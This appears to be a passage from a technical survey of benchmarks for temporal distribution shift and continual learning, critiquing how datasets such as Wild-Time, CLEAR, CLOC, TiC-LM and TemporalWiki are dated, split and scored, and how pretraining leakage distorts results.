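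Ordering a dataset by an unsuitable date can introduce artificial changes. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which a model predicts a preprint's subject category from its title. The titles are sorted by the date the record was updated, so a 2008 paper revised in 2015 can count as a paper from 2015. The dataset has 69,400 titles for 2008, 229,161 for 2009 and 56,295 for 2010. Research output does not triple in one year and fall below its earlier level the next, so the peak probably comes from bulk edits to old records.

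Dates can also be too coarse. To protect patients, the hospital database MIMIC-IV gives each admission only a three-year range. Twelve years of records therefore form four periods, and a change in 2014 looks the same as a change in 2016.

### Photographs in upload order

Three image streams show how much the other choices matter.

| | CLEAR | CLOC | Continual Google Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | YFCC100M | YFCC100M | Google Landmarks V2 |
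| Size | 7.8 million images, 33,000 of them labelled | About 39 million images | About 580,000 images |
| What the model predicts | One of 11 classes | One of 712 regions | One of 10,788 landmarks |
| Periods | 11 of equal size, 10 with labels | None, only small batches | None, only small batches or single images |

YFCC100M is a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. *The CLEAR Benchmark* takes a random subset of it, sorts the images by upload date and divides them into periods of about 700,000 images each. Because the periods hold equal numbers of images, they may cover different lengths of time, so testing "one period ahead" may mean a longer gap in time at some points in the stream than at others.

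The CLEAR benchmark covers ten subjects that were expected to change, such as computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay. For each period, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, selected the 0.1% of images that best fitted each subject's description, and crowd workers then removed the mistakes. Each labelled period has 300 images in each of 11 classes, including a background class. Choosing changeable subjects increases drift. The other choices limit it, because equal class sizes rule out any change in $P(Y)$ and keeping only the best matches probably favours typical examples over unusual ones.

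Models trained on 70% of a period's data scored slightly higher on the other 30% than on the next period. The difference was 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points for networks trained from scratch, and 0.5 to 1.2 points for linear classifiers that used features learned from the unlabelled first period. The loss grew over longer gaps. One such classifier, trained on the first labelled period, scored 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth.

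The makers recommend test-then-train evaluation with whole periods in place of single examples, so that every labelled image serves for both testing and training. With $R_{i,j}$ again the accuracy on period $j$ after training on period $i$, the score over $N$ periods is

$$\text{next-domain accuracy} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_{i,i+1}.$$

By this measure, the best network trained from scratch scored 78.8%, and the best linear classifier on pretrained features scored 91.4%. The pretrained features therefore affected the score far more than the drift from one period to the next did.

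GDumb's low score on CLEAR is weaker evidence about drift than it first appears. GDumb, which stores examples and retrains from scratch, scored 66.0% within the current period, against 77.8% for the best method. *The CLEAR Benchmark* suggests that the data changes smoothly, so earlier learning stays useful. But GDumb trained each network on 2,310 stored images, while a network that carries its weights forward has seen about ten times as many by the end, an advantage it would also have on a shuffled stream.

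The other result is that filling a memory of past images mainly with recent ones raised accuracy on both the next period (from 88.8% to 90.4%) and past periods (from 90.6% to 91.7%). If the gain came from dropping outdated images, accuracy on past periods should have fallen. A simpler explanation is that a memory that favours recent images replaces its contents more often, so the model trains on more distinct images.

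Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021), in *Online Continual Learning With Natural Distribution Shifts*, built the much larger CLOC stream from the same collection. The model has to name the region where each photograph was taken. Flickr's location data provide the labels, so nobody had to label 39 million images by hand. The time span is a little uncertain because *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) gives 2007 to 2014, while *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) gives 2004 to 2014.

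*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) describes CLOC's test procedure. The first 5% of the images are for pretraining, and another 1%, spread over the stream, is for validation. The model predicts each small batch before training on it, but only the images from the first new album in the batch count towards its score. Neighbouring photographs often come from the same person on the same trip, so this rule excludes some images that would be easy to predict from the ones just before them.

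Later work mostly dropped the rule, so scores on CLOC are hard to compare. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024) lists average accuracies for several methods, including its own transformer, which takes recent examples and their labels as input while it continues to train.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal with stored images (Cai and colleagues) | 20% |
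| Nearest neighbours on fixed features | 26% |
| Earlier method that replays the stream in order | 37% to 38% |
| Transformer, past labels but no images | 18% |
| Transformer, images but no recent examples | 19% |
| Transformer, images and recent examples | 59% |
| The same with stronger image features | 70% |

The test changed as accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, so the gain may not all be progress. Bornschein and colleagues note that the initial CLOC results came from the filtered version, and that about 5% of the images would no longer download or open, which left them with 37.1 million. Their transformer also reached 18% without seeing any images, which shows that the order of the labels can itself help a model predict them.

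Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, made Continual Google Landmarks. They took a cleaned collection of landmark photographs, kept those with a Flickr upload time, removed landmarks with fewer than 25 images and sorted the rest by that time. The oldest 20% are for pretraining, and a random 10% from the whole time span are for testing what the model remembers. That leaves about 430,000 images for the stream. Removing rare landmarks uses hindsight, since nobody can tell in the first year which landmarks will eventually have 25 photographs.

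Their method keeps the image features fixed, stores the features of every past example, and gives a new image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was 35 points higher on the landmarks and 5 points higher on CLOC than that of methods that update a whole network. To check that the features alone did not explain the improvement, Prabhu and colleagues replaced the nearest neighbours with a classifier trained only on the pretraining images. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points lower, and the fixed classifier lost more than 10 points over the stream. They attribute that loss to drift, and some of it may come from landmarks that were rare or absent among the early images.

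A method that never discards anything suits this stream well because old examples rarely contradict new ones. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower, for example, has the same correct label in any year. The drift is mostly virtual, so the result is weak evidence about streams in which old labels become wrong.

### Tables in time order

Images change more slowly than many business and sensor records. For *OEBench*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 55 tabular datasets from public repositories, on subjects such as air quality, power use and fraud. Each has more than 5,000 rows and at least five features. They sorted the rows by time, removed the time columns from the inputs, filled in missing values and cut each table into windows of a suitable length, such as two hours for room occupancy and 30 days for air quality.

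They then ran several drift detectors over the windows. In 80% of the datasets, more than 10% of the windows differed detectably from a neighbouring window. No one knows the true drift points, so this figure depends on how often the detectors raise false alarms and doesn't establish that drift is nearly everywhere.

Diao and colleagues checked the detectors on artificial streams of 100 windows, in which the range of the features changed 3, 7 or 15 times. The average drift statistic rose with the number of changes, from 0.289 to 0.322 to 0.356, but only about 3%, 7% and 15% of the boundaries between windows had a real change. The statistic seems to be the share of windows in which drift was detected. If so, extending the trend back to zero changes suggests that the detectors would find drift in about 27% of windows in a stream that has none. Finding drift in 10% of windows is therefore weak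 evidence that a dataset drifts.

Comparing the original order with a shuffled one is more convincing. For room occupancy and for air quality in one district of Beijing, test errors fell steadily when the rows were shuffled but spiked suddenly in the original order. Order clearly matters in these data, but the spikes may come from daily and yearly cycles, which shuffling also removes, rather than from lasting change.

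At another Beijing station, Diao and colleagues found a pattern that repeats about once a year. They trained one decision tree on the first 11 windows and another on only windows 7 to 11. On window 12, the first tree had a loss of 0.347 and the second 0.299, so including the older data made the predictions worse. This is only one test window, and the older data might become useful again when its season returns.

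Some spikes come from bad data rather than a changing environment. One air-quality table contains a precipitation value of 999,990, where the normal range is 0 to 100. After the neural network trained on that row, its loss became enormous or infinite in the following windows. A chart of accuracy over time would show this single bad entry as a collapse at a precise date.

Diao and colleagues sorted all 55 datasets into five groups by their statistics and chose the one nearest the centre of each group for detailed tests. One of the five is an insect stream that Souza and colleagues had sorted by temperature, so its order is not chronological. No method did best on all five. iCaRL, which stores typical examples, had the lowest error on room occupancy, and Adaptive Random Forest did on electricity prices. A neural network with no special protection against forgetting tied for the lowest error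 on the insects and on air quality.

### How Wild-Time measures the loss

Yao and colleagues wanted a standard test of whether models trained on past data still work on future data. They required each dataset to have timestamps and a natural reason to train on earlier records and test on later ones. Models also had to do substantially worse on the later records, and the decline had to be gradual. They chose gradual decline because they thought that other benchmarks already covered sudden changes and that models could more easily extrapolate from slow ones.

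Five datasets passed, giving six tasks:

- Yearbook: 37,189 portraits from American high schools, 1930 to 2013. The model predicts the student's recorded gender.
- FMoW-Time: 141,696 satellite images, 2002 to 2017, with 62 types of land use.
- MIMIC-IV: 270,617 hospital admissions, 2008 to 2019, with two tasks. One is to predict readmission within 15 days and the other is to predict death in hospital.
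- HuffPost: 63,907 news headlines, 2012 to 2018, in 11 categories.
- arXiv: about 2.06 million preprint titles, dated 2007 to 2022, in 172 categories.

The main protocol, Eval-Fix, uses a single split date. The model trains on everything before it, and evaluators test the model on each later period $t$ to get a score $R_t$. They report the average and the worst:

$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{ts}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{ts}} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{ts}} R_t,$$

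where $\mathcal{T}^{ts}$ is the set of test periods. Every period has the same weight, whatever its size. In the HuffPost test, the 3,890 headlines from 2018 count as much as the 11,721 from 2016.

The second protocol, Eval-Stream, moves the split forward one period at a time. The model updates on period $t$, and evaluators test it on the next $K$ periods:

$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{t,t+k}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{1\leq k\leq K} R_{t,t+k}.$$

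Here $T$ is the number of periods after which the evaluators test the model. $K$ is 10 years for Yearbook, 6 years for the satellite images and preprints, 3 years for the headlines, and one three-year block for the hospital records. None of these scores measures forgetting, because the evaluators never test the model on an earlier period.

The next table gives the Eval-Fix results for ordinary training, which pools all the earlier records and ignores their dates. The last column shows a check in which the training data covered all periods. All scores are percentages. They measure accuracy except for hospital deaths, where the score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

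| Task | Training years | Test years | Score in training years | Score in test years | Drop | Score in test years after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Hospital deaths | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
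| Headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| Preprint titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

(The descriptions of the satellite split disagree with one another. The years in the table are the ones that match the numbers of examples.)

The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average drop of 20%, which these figures do not support. The drops average about 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% when each is divided by its starting score. Even 11.5 points is on the high side for these datasets, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of split dates for each dataset and kept the date with the largest drop.

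The last column tests whether the scores drop because later records are harder. If they were, training on later data would not help much. Yao and colleagues report large gaps on all tasks and conclude that difficulty is not the cause. Training on all periods does recover most or all of the loss on five of the six tasks. On hospital readmission, however, it lowered the score from 61.3% to 57.2%, so drift between the training and test years cannot easily explain the drop there. The scores in this column may also be too high, because the test set contains every record from the later periods, and a model trained on data from those periods had probably seen many of its test examples.

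### Methods that were supposed to help

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 other methods. Four update a model one period at a time, including elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence. Five either try to make a model rely on patterns that hold in every setting or blend training examples. Three of these five need predefined settings, so the researchers cut the training years into overlapping windows and treated each window as a setting. Two methods first learn image features without labels, and the last averages a model's weights during training.

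| Task | Ordinary training | Best other method | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | Weight averaging | 84.3 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 | Weight averaging | 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 | Elastic weight consolidation | 66.4 |
| Hospital deaths | 72.9 | CORAL, which aligns features across windows | 78.0 |
| Headlines | 70.4 | Mixup, which blends pairs of examples | 71.2 |
| Preprint titles | 45.9 | Elastic weight consolidation | 50.4 |

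At least one method beat ordinary training on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, which used satellite images, weight averaging came within 0.01 points of it. But no single method beat ordinary training on more than three tasks, so someone who had to choose a method before seeing future data would have had little reason to choose anything other than ordinary training.

Several of the gains are also uncertain. Over three runs, the standard deviation for ordinary training was 6.2 points on Yearbook and 9.0 on hospital deaths, in both cases larger than the best method's advantage. The result on preprint titles is clearer. Continuing to train on each new year scored 50.3%, against 45.9% for pooled training, and it also did better with two other language models. Updating year by year biases a model towards the latest years, which helps if the near future resembles them. This bias doesn't always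 help, since the same approach scored 44.3% on the satellite images, almost 10 points below pooled training.

Yao and colleagues suggest that continual-learning methods did poorly because most are designed to prevent forgetting, whereas Wild-Time tests models only on future data. They add that the methods designed to help with future tasks had been shown to work mainly on artificial streams such as Split CIFAR. Results from Eval-Stream mostly agreed with those from the fixed split.

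### How common is drift, and what causes it?

Wild-Time cannot be used to estimate how often models decay, because a dataset had to show decay to be included. Yao and colleagues describe two datasets they left out. In one, a model predicts precipitation from weather measurements. It scored 46.1% on later months when trained on earlier months and 47.6% when trained on all months, so there was no clear loss to study. In the other, a model predicts how strongly drugs bind to their targets, and its performance fell suddenly in 2017 instead of gradually. Engineers whose data resemble the precipitation records might never need to worry about old training data, but they could not learn this from an average over Wild-Time's tasks.

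Other choices in preparing a dataset hide drift. The original HuffPost collection has 41 categories, but Wild-Time keeps only 11, all of which occur in every year. The test therefore leaves out new and abandoned categories, although adding or dropping categories is one of the most obvious ways a news site changes.

Ordering a dataset by date does not show why a model's score drops. In all the Wild-Time datasets, both the class proportions and the inputs change over time. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate changes in $P(X)$ from changes in $P(Y \mid X)$, so a falling score could come from either or both.

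Some of the drift in the hospital records may come from a change in how diagnoses and treatments were coded. Wild-Time describes the inputs as ICD-9 codes, which are standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. American hospitals switched to a new set, ICD-10, in October 2015, in the middle of the first test period. If the later records contain new codes, many of them would have been new to a model trained on data up to 2013, even if patients and treatments had stayed the same. That would fit the recovery to 91.0 on hospital deaths once the training data included the later years. The change would also have been abrupt, but grouping the records into three-year periods would make it look gradual.

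A model does not always get worse with time. On Yearbook, models trained on earlier portraits did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because hairstyles moved back towards older ones. The number of years since training is therefore only a rough guide to how far a distribution has moved.

### Is the model outdated, or are the new data harder?

Research in 2026 has returned to the question behind Wild-Time's check on difficulty. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, compare an old model with a fresh one trained on the target period itself. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$, their basic measure, the Temporal Transfer Ratio, is

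$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

with values above 1 set to 1. They build three further measures on this comparison:

- The Temporal Adaptation Score is the old model's average accuracy over the next $n$ periods, divided by the average accuracy of the fresh models on those same periods.
- The Stability Horizon is the largest number of periods ahead at which $g$ is still at least some threshold $\delta$.
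- The Drift Horizon is the number of periods until the old model's accuracy has moved far enough from its starting value. Each period adds $|A(t,t+h) - A(t,t)| - \epsilon$ to a running sum, which cannot fall below zero, and the horizon is the first $h$ at which the sum exceeds a limit $\lambda$.

Suppose a model scores 90% in its own year, then 76% and 66% in the next two. Fresh models score 80% and 75% in those years. The old model averages 71% over the two later years, 19 points below its original score. The fresh models average 77.5%, so 12.5 of those points reflect harder data and 6.5 come from using an old model. The Temporal Adaptation Score is $71/77.5 = 0.92$. The ratio $g$ is 0.95 in the first later year and 0.88 in the second, so with $\delta = 0.9$ the Stability Horizon is one year.

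Iovine and colleagues report a similar case from Yearbook. Around 1970, one model scored about 99% on its own year and 77% on the following years, but its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%, which implies that the fresh models averaged roughly 86%. They conclude that later portraits are intrinsically harder and that most of the drop is not due to a failure to adapt.

This depends on the fresh models being as good as possible, which is doubtful. Yearbook has only about 465 training portraits a year in the early 1970s, and a model trained on so few may do badly for lack of data. In Wild-Time's check, a model trained on portraits from all years scored 94.6% on those after 1970. The two tests cover different years and the check may overstate accuracy, but the result suggests that the later portraits are not very hard for a well-trained model. The same doubt applies to the satellite images,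 where the fresh models averaged at most 33%, far below the 58% that a model trained on pooled data in Wild-Time scored on images from its own training period.

A score relative to a weak standard can also make comparisons between methods misleading. On the satellite images, simple continued training was slightly more accurate than synaptic intelligence on both current data (32.5% against 30.8%) and future data (27.1% against 26.8%), but it had a lower Temporal Adaptation Score (75.9% against 80.1%). Synaptic intelligence scores higher partly because it is measured against its own fresh models, which are worse.

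Iovine and colleagues report a Drift Horizon of about six years for most methods on the satellite images, and interpret it as a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working. But they tested only six years ahead and entered a 7 whenever a model had not reached its horizon by then. For continued training, eight of the ten starting years have a 7, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the test. The Drift Horizon also compares a model with its own earlier accuracy rather than with a fresh model, so harder data would trigger it too.

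These measures show how long an old model stays useful, which helps in deciding how often to retrain. Despite the paper's title, they do not show how quickly a model recovers after a change, because the model does not update between $t$ and $\tau$.

*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a similar grid to compare network architectures, but trains each model on all the data up to a cutoff instead of a single period. This is closer to how many teams retrain, and it avoids the shortage of data in any one year. But a later cutoff also means a larger training set. If a model trained on data up to 2015 does better on 2016 than one trained on data up to 2010, it may be because the data is newer or just because there is more of it. Drawing the same number of training examples for each cutoff would separate the two effects.

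All these tests use past data, so their builders already know what happened later. They can pick the split date with the largest drop in performance, or keep only the landmarks that turned out to be popular. *Impermanent* (2026) avoids this by testing forecasts live. Models predict software development activity on GitHub before it happens, and the benchmark scores them once the outcomes arrive, so nobody can choose test data based on the results. But a live test takes as long as the period it covers, which for Yearbook would be 84 years.

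## How are time-ordered streams built for models pretrained on web data?

A language model needs no human labels, because the label for each stretch of text is the next token (a word or part of one). Any dated collection of text can therefore become a time-ordered stream. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from labelled tasks to a stream of text. Virtual drift occurs when new subjects appear, and real drift when the right continuation of the same opening words changes. For example, the right continuation of "The president of the United States is" changed in January 2021.

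Much of the dated text comes from Common Crawl, an archive that releases a new copy of part of the web roughly every month. Wikipedia also releases full snapshots, and news articles have publication dates. Builders usually treat each release as one time period and test models on pages held out from it or on another source with matching dates. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikipedia snapshots, *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) uses captioned images from the web, and *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) uses web text.

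| | TemporalWiki | TiC-CLIP, largest stream | TiC-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | English Wikipedia | Common Crawl images and captions | Common Crawl text |
| Time span | August to December 2021 | 2014 to 2022 | May 2013 to July 2024 |
| Periods | 4 monthly updates | 7, mostly single years | 114 monthly releases |
| Size | About 350 million tokens per update | 12.7 billion pairs | 2.9 trillion tokens, of which models trained on up to 440 billion |
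| Starting point | GPT-2, trained further on the August snapshot | Random weights | Random weights |
| Costlier alternative | Continue training on each full snapshot | Retrain from scratch every period | Retrain from scratch about every two years |
| Reported saving | 12 times | 2.7 to 4 times | 2.6 times |

### Training on what changed in Wikipedia

To make an update, Jang and colleagues compare two consecutive Wikipedia snapshots and keep only the new articles and changed sentences, about 8% of the text. For testing, they compare snapshots of Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii), and sort the facts into changed and unchanged. Wikidata and Wikipedia do not change at the same time, so they keep a changed fact only if the update includes its subject's article and that article mentions the object. This rule and some further filters cut the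 changed facts for the first update from 1,209,272 to 1,776.

The score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. The values below are much higher because the triples are not natural sentences. These values come from the last update, from November to December.

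| Training since August | Time per update | Perplexity, unchanged facts | Perplexity, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 357 | 452 |
| Full snapshots | 24 hours | 381 | 435 |
| Changed text only | 2.5 hours | 392 | 365 |
| Changed text mixed with August text | 6 hours | 314 | 323 |
| Changed text, updating only added parameters | 2 hours | 334 | 375 |

Training only on the changed text taught the model more about the changed facts than training on whole snapshots did, in about a tenth of the time. But it left the model worse on unchanged facts than if it had not been updated, and in the October to November update its average perplexity was also worse than with full snapshots (416 against 360). The 12-fold saving is for the method in the last row, which avoided this forgetting. None of these methods retrains from scratch, so the saving is relative to continued training on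 a lot of text the model has already seen.

Jang and colleagues report that a model trained only on changed text forgot more with each update. Its perplexity on unchanged facts was 6%, 15%, 33% and then 10% above the August model's, so the last update doesn't fit that pattern, and four updates are too few to establish a trend.

An edit need not reflect a change in the world. If an editor in 2021 adds the birthplace of a painter who died in 1950, the procedure can count this as a fact that changed in 2021, although nothing about the painter changed.

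### What the comparison with retraining measures

Garg and colleagues trained CLIP models and tested whether they could pick the right caption for an image from each year. Most methods get the same amount of computing, $C$, in every period. The comparison model, which they call the Oracle, starts from scratch each time on all the data so far, and gets $tC$ in period $t$. Over $T$ periods it uses

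$$C(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,C,$$

which is $(T+1)/2$ times as much as the other methods. With seven periods this ratio is 4, and with the four periods of their two smaller streams, made from Flickr and Reddit images, it is 2.5. These are the savings they report. The size of the saving thus follows from the number of periods and the computing rule, and the experiment tests whether the cheaper method can keep up in accuracy. The results below, in percent, are for the middle of three sizes of the Common Crawl stream. ImageNet is a standard test of photographs in 1,000 classes.

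| Training in each period | Captions, current year | Captions, earlier years | Captions, later years | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 58.4 | 52.6 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| Continue on new and all old data | 57.3 | 62.1 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| Retrain from scratch | 58.6 | 64.3 | 41.8 | 53.6 |

Replaying old data helped a lot on earlier years and on ImageNet, but hardly at all on later years. With about 50% more compute, continued training reached 53.0% on ImageNet, closing most of the gap with retraining while still using 2.7 times less compute. Drift doesn't fully explain the low scores on later years, because their average gives the most weight to the earliest models, which had trained the least.

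Retraining in all 114 periods of TiC-LM would take far too much compute, so Li and colleagues retrained seven times and always tested the latest retrained model. Their scores are differences in log-perplexity from a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a score of 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher than that model's. All the models in the table have 3 billion parameters.

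| Training | Total tokens | Current month | Earlier months | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old data | 440 billion | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.154 |
| Half new, half old data | 220 billion | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.171 |
| Seven models from scratch | 1.16 trillion | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.163 |

The runs with old data also lower the peak learning rate over time. With 440 billion tokens, continued training with replay matches the retrained series on earlier months and beats it on the other two measures, using 2.6 times less computing. But its final model has then seen twice as many tokens as the last retrained model. When both have seen 220 billion, the retrained series does better on all three measures, even though its models are often a year or more out of date.

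The best amount of past data to replay also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on the documentation of successive releases of two software libraries, using a score where lower is better. Replaying all past months equally improved the score on current releases of NumPy, which dates from 1995, from 0.070 to 0.038. It worsened the score for PyTorch, released in 2016, from −0.002 to 0.119, because much of the replayed text was older than the library.

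Perplexity is only a rough guide to how useful a model is. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that continued training on newer text improves performance on practical tasks by only a fraction as much as fine-tuning on examples from the target period.

### Why a crawl date is not the date of a text

Common Crawl records when its crawler fetched a page, which can be long after the text was written. A fact may change in March, a newspaper may report the change in April, and a Wikipedia editor may add it in June. The crawler may still fetch a copy of the old article from another site years later.

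*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested which month's version of Wikipedia each language model predicted best, using monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. The RedPajama models had trained on a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but they predicted versions from mid-2019 best. A search of their training data found that this was because over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes three copies of a March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot, predicted versions from March 2020 best.

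Outdated pages can turn an abrupt change in the world into a gradual drift in the stream. Suppose a fact changes overnight, and each month website owners correct 3% of the pages that are still wrong. After a year, $1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 31\%$ of the pages will be right, and after two years 52%. TiC-LM found a similar delay in models, which often predicted a given month's Wikipedia text best only after training on crawls from years later. As an explanation, Li and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl's copies of Wikipedia may lag behind the live site.

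Removing duplicates can help, but old content may still get a late date, and updated pages may be lost. Garg and colleagues date each image and caption by the first crawl that contains them. For a sample of 10,000 Flickr images, these dates correlated clearly with the upload dates. But the number of new pairs rises from 176 million in 2015 to 1.9 billion in 2017. This probably reflects wider crawling more than a tenfold growth in images, so many images dated 2017 may be older. Li and colleagues remove duplicates only within each month, because an updated page may differ from the old one in only a few important facts. Unchanged pages can therefore reappear in later months.

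Web crawls still drift over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that documents in datasets made from Common Crawl have become longer and their topics have shifted. Performance also drops more when models train on past data and test on future data than the reverse. This may be partly because later crawls contain many copies of old text, while earlier crawls contain no later text.

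### When the model has already seen the future

A crawl date is the latest date a text could have been written. This matters because a pretrained model may already have been trained on the "future" part of an old archive.

Take a model trained on data up to the end of 2025, and test it on a stream of news from 2015 to 2020. Each month it reads the latest articles and predicts the outcomes of coming events. Suppose it would get 60% right without hindsight, but it remembers 40% of the outcomes from 2015 and 60% of those from 2020, because the web holds more about recent events. If it remembers a share $m$ of the outcomes, its measured accuracy is

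$$m + (1-m) \times 0.6,$$

which gives 76% in 2015 and 84% in 2020. The model seems to improve with experience, although its ability to forecast never changed.

Leakage also makes real improvements look smaller. Suppose a new updating method raises true forecasting accuracy from 60% to 70%. If the model has memorized half of the outcomes, its measured accuracy rises only from 80% to 85%. Leakage can also cause errors, such as when the model names the 2025 British prime minister in answer to a question from the 2017 part of the stream. Training on the 2017 articles would then correct the model by returning it to older facts, but the test is meant to measure how well it adapts to new ones.

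TiC-CLIP contains some evidence that pretraining on recent data can hide drift. OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, did about 8% worse on captions from 2021 and 2022 than OpenCLIP models trained on data up to 2022. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. The newer models did not lose accuracy on those years, so anyone who tested only them might have concluded that the data had not drifted. The pattern remained when Garg and colleagues trained new models without the test examples. Removing exact copies of the test examples from the training data is therefore not enough, because other data from the same period can give a model much of the same knowledge.

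*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage more directly, using twelve language models, each trained on data up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The models rate news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When the previous year's model rated each headline, a rating one standard deviation more favourable went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines from 2014 to 2024, the difference was 0.330 percentage points.

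Knowledge of later events is a plausible reason for the difference, and Yan, Tang and colleagues think better training data is an unlikely cause. But the models' average score on general language tests also rises, from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model, so some of the later models' advantage may come from understanding headlines better.

### Dated models and new questions

One way to ensure that a model hasn't already seen the stream's data is to start from one whose training data end before the stream begins. TiC-CLIP and TiC-LM start from random weights. TemporalWiki starts from GPT-2, released in 2019, but using a model from 2026 instead would remove this protection.

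The main drawback is the amount of computing required. Each of the twelve dated models has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 24,000 hours in total. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) went up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Its models approach LLaMA-7B, from 2023, on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, so they are far behind current systems. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) also accepts weaker performance in exchange for a strict cutoff. Results from such models may not hold for much larger ones, which could forget less or adapt differently.

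The later stages of training must also exclude information from after the cutoff. Modern language models write many of the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and these can contain recent knowledge. Yan, Tang and colleagues restrict the examples to words from a dated source document plus a list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that historical collections that appear to end at a certain date can still contain later information. A scanned book might include a modern preface, for example.

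Data preparation can also let later data influence earlier parts of the stream. Li and colleagues left out a standard quality filter because its makers had trained it on data from all months. Garg and colleagues found that a filter based on existing CLIP models kept a larger share of old images than of new ones.

The other remedy is to collect test questions about events that happened after the models' training data end. *FutureSim* (2026) has 330 questions about events settled between January 1 and March 28, 2026. It replays this period day by day to test agents, which are language models that can search and run commands. An agent starts with 7.12 million news articles, and another 244,000 become available over the 88 simulated days.

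This lets researchers test the strongest models available at the time, but only on a short, small stream. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, an accuracy near 50% on 330 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. For a single month's questions, the standard error would be nearly 5 points, so researchers could detect only a large change in accuracy during the stream. Models trained on data from after March 2026 may also know the answers, which would make the questions unsuitable for testing them.

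### Ordered tasks for agents

FutureSim follows real dates, but most recent task streams for agents do not. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) partly does, ordering software problems reported on GitHub mainly by creation date and then by difficulty, with easier ones first. The fixes are public, so a newer model may already have seen them.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 subtasks, ordered by difficulty and by how far earlier skills can be reused. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments in ladders of five levels. It also describes LifelongAgentBench, whose database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks build on shared skills. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a machine-learning research project in which the agent writes and runs code. According to *PATH-Bench* (2026), many other agent tests put tasks in a random order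 that ignores how they relate. This order contains no drift, so these tests can measure whether an agent learns from experience but not whether it copes with change.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) adds drift at a known point. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Because the researchers invented these conventions, the agent can't have learned them in pretraining.

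They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. If the average scores are $\bar r^{sf}$ and $\bar r^{sl}$ and the highest possible score is $r_{max}$, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{sf} - \bar r^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{sl}}.$$

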